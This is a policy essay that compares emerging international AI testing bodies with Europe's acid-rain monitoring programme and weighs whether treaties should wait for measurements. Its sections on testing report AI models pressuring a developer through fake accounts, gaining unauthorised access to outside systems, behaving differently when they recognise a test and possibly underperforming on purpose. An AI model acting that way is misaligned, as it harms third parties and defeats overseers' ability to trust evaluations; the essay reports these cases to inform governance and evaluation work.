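Because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, it has direct access to the two leaders, which the expert bodies lack. This arrangement also exposes AI safety to disputes over trade and technology. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

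### China builds an organisation of its own

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The organisation will be headquartered in Shanghai and aims to promote international cooperation on AI and make the technology "beneficial, safe and fair". The published summary does not mention testing models or collecting data.

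A separate Chinese proposal deals more directly with measurement. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invited organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and other resources for evaluating AI models. If this attracts members, there could be two groups developing test methods, one that includes the United States and one that includes China. East Asia's air pollution experts had a similar problem with rival forums.

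But countries do not have to choose a side. Kazakhstan signed the Shanghai agreement and joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and AI supply chains. China's foreign ministry has said that it is willing to keep talking to the United States and that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

### How do these institutions compare with EMEP?

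The table compares the five efforts with EMEP as it was in 1988, when its funding protocol came into force. Some entries are judgement calls.

| Institution | Common methods | Its own flow of data | Secure joint funding | Both rivals inside | Line to a negotiating forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMEP in 1988 | Yes, mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, the Executive Body |
| International AI Safety Report | No, it reviews others' tests | No | No, relies on Britain | In 2025; only China in 2026 | Weak, through AI summits |
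| UN Scientific Panel | No, it reviews others' tests | No | Partly, through UN support | Scientists from both, but the US voted against | Weak, one more Dialogue planned |
| Measurement Network | Partly, first guidance in 2026 | Occasional exercises | No | Only the US | No |
| US–China dialogue | No | No, only alerts about incidents | No | Yes | Yes, the trade talks and leaders' meetings |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | None announced | None announced | Not known | Only China | Not known |

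Plenty of scientific assessment already exists. Two groups of distinguished scientists review much of the same evidence, and a third would have to work from the same incomplete data. But the table lists no joint monitoring that includes both leading powers.

The Measurement Network comes closest to EMEP's technical work, but its membership is more like that of the OECD programme of 1972, which had to estimate Eastern emissions from outside. The network has one advantage over that programme. Many Chinese developers let anyone download their models, so its members can test those without China's help. They cannot independently test models that Chinese companies keep private, and Beijing has no reason to accept scores from tests it did not help design.

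EMEP had its measurements and its negotiators in one structure, but for AI they are in separate institutions. The network has the beginnings of a common method, but its work doesn't feed into any negotiation. The US–China dialogue, which has the attention of both leaders, lacks data. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected in November would have been a first step towards providing it.

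## Where does the air-pollution model break down for AI?

AI differs from sulphur in six ways that matter to a joint measurement body. AI changes much faster, some test results are dangerous to publish, and most of the evidence is inside companies. Models can also behave differently when tested, the harms people fear most have not happened, and governments and companies want stronger AI, which is what the body would be measuring. A well-designed body could largely make up for the speed of change, but it could do very little about the desire for stronger AI. The other four problems fall in between, roughly in the order listed.

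### AI changes faster than air pollution

The OECD programme of 1972 produced its first evaluation 14 months after its first measurements. EMEP had been running for eight years when governments adopted the first binding cuts. The data stayed useful despite these delays because sulphur emissions change slowly. The parties to the Helsinki Protocol cut theirs by about 48 per cent in 13 years, or roughly 5 per cent a year, so a 14-month-old figure was typically out by about 6 per cent.

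AI time horizons, the length of task that models can complete half the time, double about every 3.6 months by the estimate of Kinniment and colleagues. Over 14 months and over two years, they would grow by factors of

$$2^{14/3.6}\approx 15 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2^{24/3.6}\approx 100$$

If the best model could do one-hour tasks when measurements began, the best model at the first evaluation could do 15-hour tasks. This result depends heavily on the doubling time. With METR's older long-run doubling time of 196 days, task length would grow by a factor of about 4.5 over 14 months and 13 over two years. At the faster rate behind the 15-hour figure, task length would grow from one hour to about 50,000 working years over EMEP's eight years, so the trend should not be extended that far.

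AI risk assessments can already come out months after the date they cover. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The review was published on 5 November, almost four months later, and time horizons double in about that time. It took this long even though Anthropic cooperated and gave METR unusually good access.

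Much of the delay is organisational, though. The scientists of 1972 had to set up stations and wait for the weather to vary, whereas testers can run a new model through an existing set of tasks within days if they have the staff. Expert reviews can be quick too. METR (2026) published its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in March 2026, a month after the date of the version it reviewed. Physical inputs also change more slowly than software because a chip factory takes years to build, so a chip count several months old is still useful.

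Frequent testing would not remove every surprise. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". If either changes sharply from one model to the next, testers will find out only once the new model exists. A measurement body also cannot make governments negotiate faster.

### Some results are dangerous to publish

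EMEP owed much of its influence to openness, because governments and campaigners could all see the same figures and use them to compare countries. The main secret was the location of Soviet industry, and scientists found a way to work without knowing it.

AI testers have more reason to keep their findings secret than air-pollution monitors do. A model's score for finding software flaws may reveal how well a country could attack a rival's computer networks. A full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help anyone who wanted to do the same.

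The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026, argues for "selective disclosure". Evaluators should withhold dangerous test questions, ways around safeguards, and enough of the other questions to stop developers from training models on the whole test. They should normally disclose the exact version of the model, the uncertainty in the results and any ties to the developer.

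How much evaluators release also depends on the audience. The public gets enough to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as governments and evaluation networks, can receive more under suitable controls, and developers may need the details of a weakness to fix it. Evaluators can explain how they wrote and checked dangerous questions without publishing them, and perhaps add some invented examples.

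This would preserve much of what officials need. The institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74 to 89. A second model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. Officials can learn this without seeing the questions, but they have to trust the evaluators that the questions were good.

Companies have a more cautious default. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, drawn from discussions among AI developers, also proposes three levels of disclosure for biological tests: public, trusted experts only, and private. Under its approach, information goes to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this is safe, whereas the Canadian institute would publish unless there was a reason not to. A joint body would have to choose between these defaults. The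 Measurement Network had not settled this by February 2026, when UK AISI listed what to share and what to withhold among the network's open questions.

Even justified secrecy has drawbacks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives three reasons for evaluators to publish their evidence as well as their conclusions. Companies can learn in detail how their competitors handle safety. Scientists outside the industry, who do not profit from faster development, can help set standards. And everyone can judge whether the evaluators did a good job. Cotra works at METR, so the argument is partly about how outsiders should judge Cotra's own employer.

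The third reason matters most for a body whose members distrust one another. A Chinese official who received only a final score from an American laboratory would have little reason to believe it. The Canadian proposal relies on a circle of trusted recipients, and its example is the Measurement Network, which does not include China. Britain and the United States both belong to that network, yet *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that they should share some kinds of information, withhold others and decide on the rest case by case. A body that included both the United States and China would have rivals inside the trusted circle.

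The history of nuclear safety cooperation suggests that countries may find it harder to monitor AI together than air pollution. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

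But governments have taken measurements together before while keeping secrets. The border calculations did not reveal where Soviet factories were, and the seismologists let each government decide whether an event was a nuclear test. Many AI results, such as scores in mathematics or translation, are much less sensitive than results on weapons. A joint body could publish the less sensitive results and restrict the rest, though anyone who could not check the restricted findings would trust them less.

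### Most of the evidence is inside companies

Norway could measure the sulphur that fell on its territory without Britain's permission. Outsiders can test an AI model that is on sale, but without the company's permission they cannot see how the company trained it, what it does internally, or which stronger models the company has not released.

Counting those unreleased models can change the estimated pace of progress. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old pace. In Mowshowitz's view, that argument no longer fits once the internal models are included, and the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

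In METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

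The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. These led them to think the company's system for catching misbehaviour by its own models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have trusted that system too much, and no measuring station outside the company could have corrected the mistake.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, though it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. A joint body working on these terms could report only what the company allowed.

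Independent evidence can also support a company's case. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research (METR, 2026). METR found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

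Without such evidence, the public depends on what companies disclose. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in filters meant to stop models from helping build biological weapons. The gap became public because Anthropic described it in its own risk report.

Physical evidence offers only a partial way around this problem. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares the governance of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It concludes that software, knowledge and other nonphysical assets are far harder to govern than physical ones, and that effective systems of control mostly concentrate on physical assets. For AI, a count of chips and data centres shows who could train a frontier model, but not whether a particular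 model is safe.

Outsiders need inside access to AI companies to learn about the models themselves. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access as its own risk assessors. Anthropic also gave them company computers and office space, and it could not veto the publication of their risk analysis.

Giving an evaluator access does not guarantee that others can check its findings. For example, Anthropic cut material from METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research speed-up. METR had the right to state whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also warned that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, which readers could not judge for themselves.

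Voluntary access also makes comparisons difficult. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) describes a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Companies could drop out without public notice, and METR avoided inviting comparisons between them. These terms probably helped METR recruit four competitors. But sulphur figures put pressure on governments because anyone could compare countries. Laws could require companies to give inspectors access on equal terms, but the United States and China would have to pass them because a joint measurement body could not.

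### Models can react to being tested

Sampling rain does not change how polluted it is, but AI models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. Suppose a model does something harmful in 5 per cent of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, evaluators will record harmful behaviour in 1 per cent of them. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 96 per cent of tests, they will record 0.2 per cent. The successor will appear five times as safe, although it is no safer in real use.

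Evaluators already disagree about how to interpret such improvements. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested, and newer models behaved better. But they disagreed about whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were more aware of being evaluated. In March, METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's report on sabotage risk was also about test awareness. Anthropic accepts that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

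Test results can also look worse than real behaviour, because a model told that its target is simulated may do things that it would refuse to do to a real one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet.

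Developers can also train models towards a test, with or without meaning to. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, 64 of the tasks (about 34 per cent) in the collection behind one of METR's earlier time-horizon benchmarks had public solutions. Models had almost certainly seen some of these solutions in training. The benchmark used only 97 tasks from the collection, and it is unclear how many of the 64 were among them. Cotra similarly argues that when a test measures whether a model behaves as intended, it is hard to tell whether training has improved the model or merely taught it to do well on the test.

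EMEP could publish its manual of methods without making its measurements less reliable, because no power station could prepare for a rain sample. But an AI testing body that published all its questions would soon have to replace them. The Canadian AI Safety Institute warns that developers can also use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators have to keep a large proportion of their tests secret.

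In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests and emit less nitrogen oxides during them. Researchers had measured the cars' emissions on the road and found them higher than in the laboratory. The equivalent for AI would be to compare test results with records of how customers and staff use a model, but developers hold those records.

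If a model recognises that it is being tested, this distorts measurements of its ability less than measurements of its behaviour. A model that solves a difficult unpublished problem has the ability to solve it, whether or not it recognised the test. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model might have done badly on purpose. New, secret questions are a fairly good defence against memorised answers, but nobody yet has a comparably good defence against a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test. To address this, a joint body needs better science as well as better rules.

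### The worst harms have not happened

Acid rain damaged lakes gradually, so scientists had a record of many years from which to work out its effects and sources.

Unlike air pollution, the AI harms that cause the most alarm, such as a catastrophic loss of human control, have left no record. Cotra writes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra also thinks it is hard to say confidently how large the risk could be even a few months ahead, because AI might suddenly start to improve itself much faster.

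The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence of safety. If developers released 100 equally risky models and none caused a disaster, the risk for each release could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). New models are also more capable than old ones, so this calculation may understate their risk.

Smaller incidents do happen, but companies can miss them. When Anthropic first looked for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, it searched about 141,000 test records and found three. In August 2026, while gathering records to share with METR, it discovered a fourth, which had happened in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further cases as serious. Anthropic took seven months to notice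 the January case even though it had the records, and a developer that kept fewer records might never have found it.

People can also disagree about the cause of an AI incident even when they have a full record of it, because they may have to judge whether the system had misaligned goals. Scientists who traced sulphur to a power station did not have to consider goals at all. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, pointed out that the company had told Congress that such incidents were best understood as the result of a faulty set-up, not as evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic later backed away from that statement.

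The evidence on acid rain was less clear than it can seem, since Britain long disputed the damage and West Germany acted on unreliable surveys. The discovery of the ozone hole suggests that a long record of measurements can reveal unexpected harm, and the limits on CFCs suggest that governments do not always wait for complete proof.

A joint body could keep a common record of incidents and near misses, and investigate the worst ones. This would help with harms that range from small to large, such as break-ins by AI agents, but less with a harm whose first serious case was also the worst.

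### Everyone wants the thing being measured

Sulphur was a waste product of generating electricity. When West German power companies fitted equipment to remove it, their customers received the same electricity at a higher price. AI companies, however, sell capability, so a limit on capability limits their product.

Levy's "tote-board diplomacy" relied on governments being embarrassed to rank high in a published table of sulphur emissions. A company or country would be glad to advertise a high rank in a table of AI capability, so publishing one might encourage lower-ranked competitors to spend more.

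The pressure also affects companies that favour restraint. Calvin criticised Anthropic for, among other things, making deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and spending heavily on using AI to speed up its own research. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Dario Amodei said these were ordinary business and argued that Anthropic has much more influence on other companies' safety practices if it is at the frontier. A company that believes this has a reason to keep up with its competitors even if it would like all of them to slow down.

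*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a model in which technology races are particularly dangerous when the competitors are closely matched. In the same model, spending on safety can increase the risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. If this is right, accurate measurements showing that the United States and China are almost level might make both hurry.

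A cap on capability would also affect countries unequally. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. By one account in the same review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Whichever country was behind in AI could object to a cap for the same reason, even if the cap were based on good measurements.

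Sulphur pollution also had known remedies. Governments could order power stations to fit filters or burn cleaner fuel, and engineers could estimate the cost. There is not yet a comparable way to remove the danger from a frontier AI model while leaving its other capabilities intact. Safeguards are meant to do something like this, but they work less well for dual-use skills such as finding software flaws.

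There are some grounds for optimism. A few companies in two countries develop almost all the leading models, so an agreement needs the consent of far fewer parties than the Air Convention did. The small number of companies making CFCs also helped the ozone negotiators. And although everyone wants capable models, hardly anyone wants one that helps terrorists or escapes its owner's control. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed some training to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026, so companies will sometimes give up speed.

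According to one study in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both had an interest in keeping the weapons from everyone else. The study suggests that a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what would make AI stable and what they would gain from restraint.

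A joint body might help the two countries reach that understanding by concentrating on dangers both want to avoid, such as AI agents that break into other people's systems. But if either government decided that the lead in AI was worth the danger, it would mostly learn from better measurements how far ahead or behind it was.

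## Should binding commitments wait for the measurements?

Better measurements can make an agreement easier or harder to reach, depending on what they show. Suppose each of two states would lose 2 units by following a rule and thinks the rule would spare it only 1 unit of harm, so neither signs. If joint measurements then show that the rule would spare each state 5 units of harm, both gain 3 by signing. People who want to measure first are hoping for this kind of discovery.

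Suppose a rule would leave one state 4 units better off and the other 2 units worse off. Before measurements show which state would lose, each has an even chance of either result and expects to gain 1, so both sign. If they wait for the measurements, the state that would lose refuses, even though the two together would have gained 2. The other state could still make the rule acceptable by paying it 3, which would leave each of them 1 better off, but they would have to agree on the payment.

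Scholars have drawn opposite conclusions from real negotiations about how uncertainty affects agreement. In *Learning and international environmental agreements*, Kolstad and Ulph (2008) cite Oran Young's view that uncertainty helps governments agree, because positions harden once each government knows whether it will win or lose. They also cite Richard Cooper, who studied cooperation on public health and concluded that countries cooperate only after resolving most of the uncertainty.

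Governments already know something about who would gain from an AI agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a cap that froze today's positions would favour the United States. But neither government knows who will lead in five years or whose hospitals and power grids would suffer most from an accident. A rule about such accidents therefore has a better chance of looking fair to both.

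### Why learning can make a treaty worse

Information can't hurt a single decision-maker, who is always free to ignore it. Kolstad and Ulph show that it can hurt a group of countries. In their model, each of *N* identical countries either pollutes (*q* = 1) or does not (*q* = 0), and country *i* receives

$$V_i = q_i-\gamma\sum_j q_j$$

In the model, each of *N* countries can gain 1 unit by polluting, but its pollution reduces every country's payoff by *γ*. The value of *γ* is between 1/*N* and 1, so each country gains by polluting, although all of them would be better off if nobody did.

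Countries first decide whether to join a treaty. The members then act as a bloc, and everyone outside pollutes. A bloc of *n* members stops polluting if *nγ* is at least 1. The only stable treaty is the smallest bloc that meets this condition, because each member knows that the others would start polluting again if it left. In any larger bloc, a country could leave and still benefit from the others not polluting.

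In the model, worse damage therefore perversely leads to a smaller treaty. With ten countries and a *γ* of 0.15, seven join (7 × 0.15 = 1.05). With a *γ* of 0.55, only two join, because two are enough (2 × 0.55 = 1.1).

Suppose the ten countries think these two values are equally likely. For this invented case, Kolstad and Ulph's formulas give an expected total of −25 without any treaty and 0 with full cooperation.

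| When countries learn the damage | Average number of members | Expected total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| After all their decisions | 3 | −17.5 |
| Before deciding whether to join | 4.5 | −18.75 |
| After joining, before deciding whether to pollute | 2 | −20.5 |

Learning first produces larger treaties on average but a worse total outcome, because the extra members join only when pollution does little harm. Learning between the two decisions is worse still. It can also lead to a larger treaty, but here only if the low value is at least 90 per cent likely.

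Kolstad and Ulph offer the model as a way to understand incentives, not as a prediction, and other economists have found that the result depends on its assumptions. *Uncertainty, Learning and International Environmental Agreements* (Ulph, Pintassilgo and Finus, 2018) finds that when countries strongly dislike risk, they usually do better to wait until they know the damage. *Uncertainty and climate treaties* (Dellink and Finus, 2012) finds that learning is much more helpful when world regions can compensate one another, as the winner did in the two-state example. *The role of uncertainty and learning for the success of international climate agreements* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2013) argues that learning harms cooperation only in exceptional conditions.

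The number of countries matters too. If *N* is 2, both countries join whatever the damage, because neither can leave without destroying the treaty. The United States and China are close to this position in frontier AI, so the free-riding in Kolstad and Ulph's model is a smaller worry for them than for climate negotiators. They are more exposed to the problem in the two-state example, where one state learns from measurement that it would lose.

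A scientific body might be tempted to withhold such a finding. *Information disclosure and dynamic climate agreements* (Vosooghi and Caparrós, 2022) models this choice for the IPCC. In the model, the panel reveals everything when its estimate of the damage is above a certain level, even if this makes a good outcome less likely, and the reason to withhold findings disappears as the panel becomes perfectly informed. Withholding findings about AI would achieve little anyway, since each government can test public models for itself.

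### Cooperation collapses when nobody knows where the danger begins

Some dangers start suddenly once people cross a threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, studied this kind of danger in a game with 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on chips, which represented emissions cuts, and another €20 they could not spend on chips. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to everyone in the group, but if the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15.

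When everyone knew the threshold was 150 chips, members of a group ended with €32.50 each if they all bought 15 chips, and €16 each if none of them bought any. Other groups knew only the range in which the threshold lay. All players could announce nonbinding pledges before they bought their chips.

| Threshold | Groups that avoided the loss for certain | Players who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged |
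|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

The sharp change between the second and third rows matches the theory. Suppose everyone else does their share, and one player considers buying one fewer expensive chip. This saves €0.95, the price minus the player's own €0.05 return. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range of 10 chips, the missing chip raises the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of €1.50, so the player buys it. If the range is 20 chips, the expected loss is only €0.75, so the player keeps the money. The saving equals the expected loss at a range of 15.8 chips.

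The table is also relevant to the claim that joint work builds trust. These students had equal reason to trust one another in every row, yet far more of them kept their pledges when cheating was likely to hurt them.

By contrast, in an experiment published in 2012, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups cooperated equally well whether or not they knew how bad the disaster would be. A missing chip raises the chance of disaster by the same amount in both cases, and players can act on the average loss.

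In the 2014 game, the players knew from the start how uncertain the threshold was, whereas a measurement body would supply information along the way. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested a warning that arrived halfway through the game. Groups of six contributed money over ten rounds, knowing at first only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some groups learned that it lay between $108 and $132, and others between $84 and $156.

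If the threshold had been $120, the middle of every range, 70 per cent of the groups with the precise warning would have reached it, compared with 40 per cent of those with the vaguer warning and 30 per cent of those with none. There were only ten groups of each kind, so the difference between 70 and 30 per cent could be due to chance. Even with the precise warning, only two groups contributed the $132 ($22 per person) that would have guaranteed their safety.

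Nobody knows at what point AI becomes catastrophically dangerous, or whether there is a single point. The proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would start regulating models at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations of training compute, a ten-thousandfold range. The proposals' different purposes explain some of that range, but it is still far wider than any the students could cope with. A few years of joint measurement are unlikely to narrow it enough.

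In the same theory, however, the tolerable range grows in proportion to the loss. If each student had stood to lose €150, the balance point would have been 158 chips, wider than any range in the experiment. Two governments that both expected an enormous loss could have good reason to hold back without knowing where the threshold was. Washington's doubts about catastrophe may therefore be a bigger obstacle to an agreement than the missing threshold, and evidence that a catastrophe is possible may help more than a better estimate of where it begins.

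When the threshold is too uncertain to deter anyone, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend that governments impose penalties, like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. An AI treaty could similarly restrict chip sales to countries that don't join.

### Whose science do governments believe?

Even a precise finding has no effect if governments do not believe it. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) argues that scientific advice is more likely to be effective when the people who organise it increase its credibility, relevance and legitimacy together. Credibility means that the evidence is sound, relevance means that the advice bears on a decision somebody faces, and legitimacy means that the process treated those affected fairly.

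The European Environment Agency likewise found assessments that lack these qualities less effective, and listed participation among organisers' main design choices. The Air Convention shows that taking part is not enough. VanDeveer (1998), in *European Politics with a Scientific Face*, studied countries on Europe's periphery, many of them formerly communist. These countries contributed less research on the effects of pollution than the large Western countries and made less use of the assessments to form and defend their own positions. Their domestic institutions for turning scientific findings into policy were also weaker, and other political and economic problems seemed more pressing.

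Officials in these countries read the assessments largely as a sign of what powerful governments planned to do. If those governments agreed on which studies they needed and what goals the studies would serve, the officials concluded that European policy was moving that way and that they should pay attention. Shared science therefore influenced them partly because powerful governments backed it. *European air pollution assessments* adds that each country needs a broad scientific base of its own to follow the shared analysis.

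Most countries have no government laboratory that can test a frontier model. They would probably read a joint AI report the way Eastern European officials read EMEP's reports, as a sign of what the leading powers intended. That might be enough to bring these countries into a treaty. This would not work for the United States and China, since neither is likely to follow the other's lead.

Involving governments can make findings more legitimate to officials, but it can also make scientists trust them less. Bayer and Crippa (2025), in *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, examined governments' written comments on a draft IPCC summary and found that they tried to shape it to suit their national interests. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, argue that authors can also bias a report towards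 their own country's government.

### The case for a shared scientific picture first

In 2024 Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, Oxford and elsewhere proposed international scientific assessments of AI's risks. Governments have since received several, so anyone who still wants to wait has to say what else they need to know. In July 2026 the EU was still asking for a credible scientific baseline, the same week António Guterres told governments not to wait.

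The best argument for waiting is that governments might limit the wrong thing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* calls model testing an immature science and quotes the British institute's view that tests cannot certify a system as safe. It also cites the researcher Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well and still be little help to a novice who wants to make a weapon. A treaty that relied on such a test could block harmless models and lose the confidence of its signatories.

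The earlier cases support this argument when an agreement is complicated. Negotiators could not have set the Oslo Protocol's national targets without EMEP's matrices, and the test ban's negotiators benefited from twenty years of rehearsal. But governments agreed on the flat 30 per cent cut in sulphur without that detail, and on the first limits on CFCs before anyone had explained the ozone hole. The American acid rain programme shows the danger of waiting for a complete account, since Congress passed limits before the final assessment appeared.

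### The case for binding limits now

People who want immediate limits reply that clear evidence of catastrophic risk may not appear until a catastrophe happens. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a treaty covering models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Auditors would examine each model, the developer's security against theft, and the developer's risk management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. The treaty could start with audits that are already possible and add better ones as research improves.

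Some of the proposals it reviews would also reverse the burden of proof. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety", so that gaps in the science count against the developer. This is one way to handle immature tests, but the requirement amounts to a ban if nobody can yet prove that a model is safe.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, openly proposes a ban. It would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². It would also restrict research that makes AI more capable, because better algorithms can achieve more with the same compute. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips,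 which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

The institute sets these limits low because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous. It also argues that delay could make an agreement impossible to verify, as chips spread to more places and more companies learn to make them. This is a stronger objection to waiting than the danger alone, because by the time a government has better evidence, it may be too late to act on it.

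The draft acknowledges major drawbacks: countries would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and the powers involved could help authoritarian governments. It also says that the political will does not exist. Every binding limit in the earlier cases came with remedies that most governments could afford, but a halt to frontier training has no such remedy. The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that governments can act early, but weaker evidence that they would do so despite drawbacks this large.

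None of the treaties Finke surveyed, on subjects from nuclear weapons to ozone, named particular conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. For AI, Finke recommends limits for a fixed period, with a new organisation that starts work at the same time. When the period ends, the organisation would specify what has to be true before AI development can safely continue. Governments would commit first and use the research to decide when to relax the limits, which reverses the usual sequence.

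Finke would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken roughly that long, so the remaining members would have some time to respond. But a country could leave about as quickly as Russia left EMEP's funding protocol, and the limits would hold only while the main powers wanted them.

### Doing both at once

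In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The tools would take time to build, so the letter is partly a request to prepare for a slowdown before anyone has agreed to one.

Dario Amodei set out a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the leading companies, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

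This approach is attractive because a government can require measurements, and give someone the power to act on them, before it knows the results. The American acid rain law of 1990 similarly paired limits with compulsory measurement, and governments tightened the Montreal Protocol as knowledge improved.

The proposed wait may be too short for a thorough review. METR took about one month to review one of Anthropic's risk reports and almost four months to review part of another, counting from the dates the reports covered. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would grow by about 45 to 75 per cent in 60 to 90 days. The wait would be useful only if evaluators had access well before it began and somebody could extend it.

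Amodei's plan is also for national legislation, which would not bind Chinese developers. It could still help an international agreement, because other governments would have more reason to believe American figures if companies were legally required to supply them. West Germany likewise cleaned up its own power stations before pressing its neighbours to follow.

### The case for neither

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. Costly rules could protect large companies from competition, because they can afford evaluators and long risk assessments more easily than small companies can.

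The concern about regulatory capture is legitimate, but a rule isn't wrong just because companies benefit from it. CFC producers expected to profit from substitutes, and West German industry wanted foreign competitors to bear the same costs. The limits on CFCs still protected the ozone layer. Governments can reduce the danger of capture by exempting small developers and paying for independent tests.

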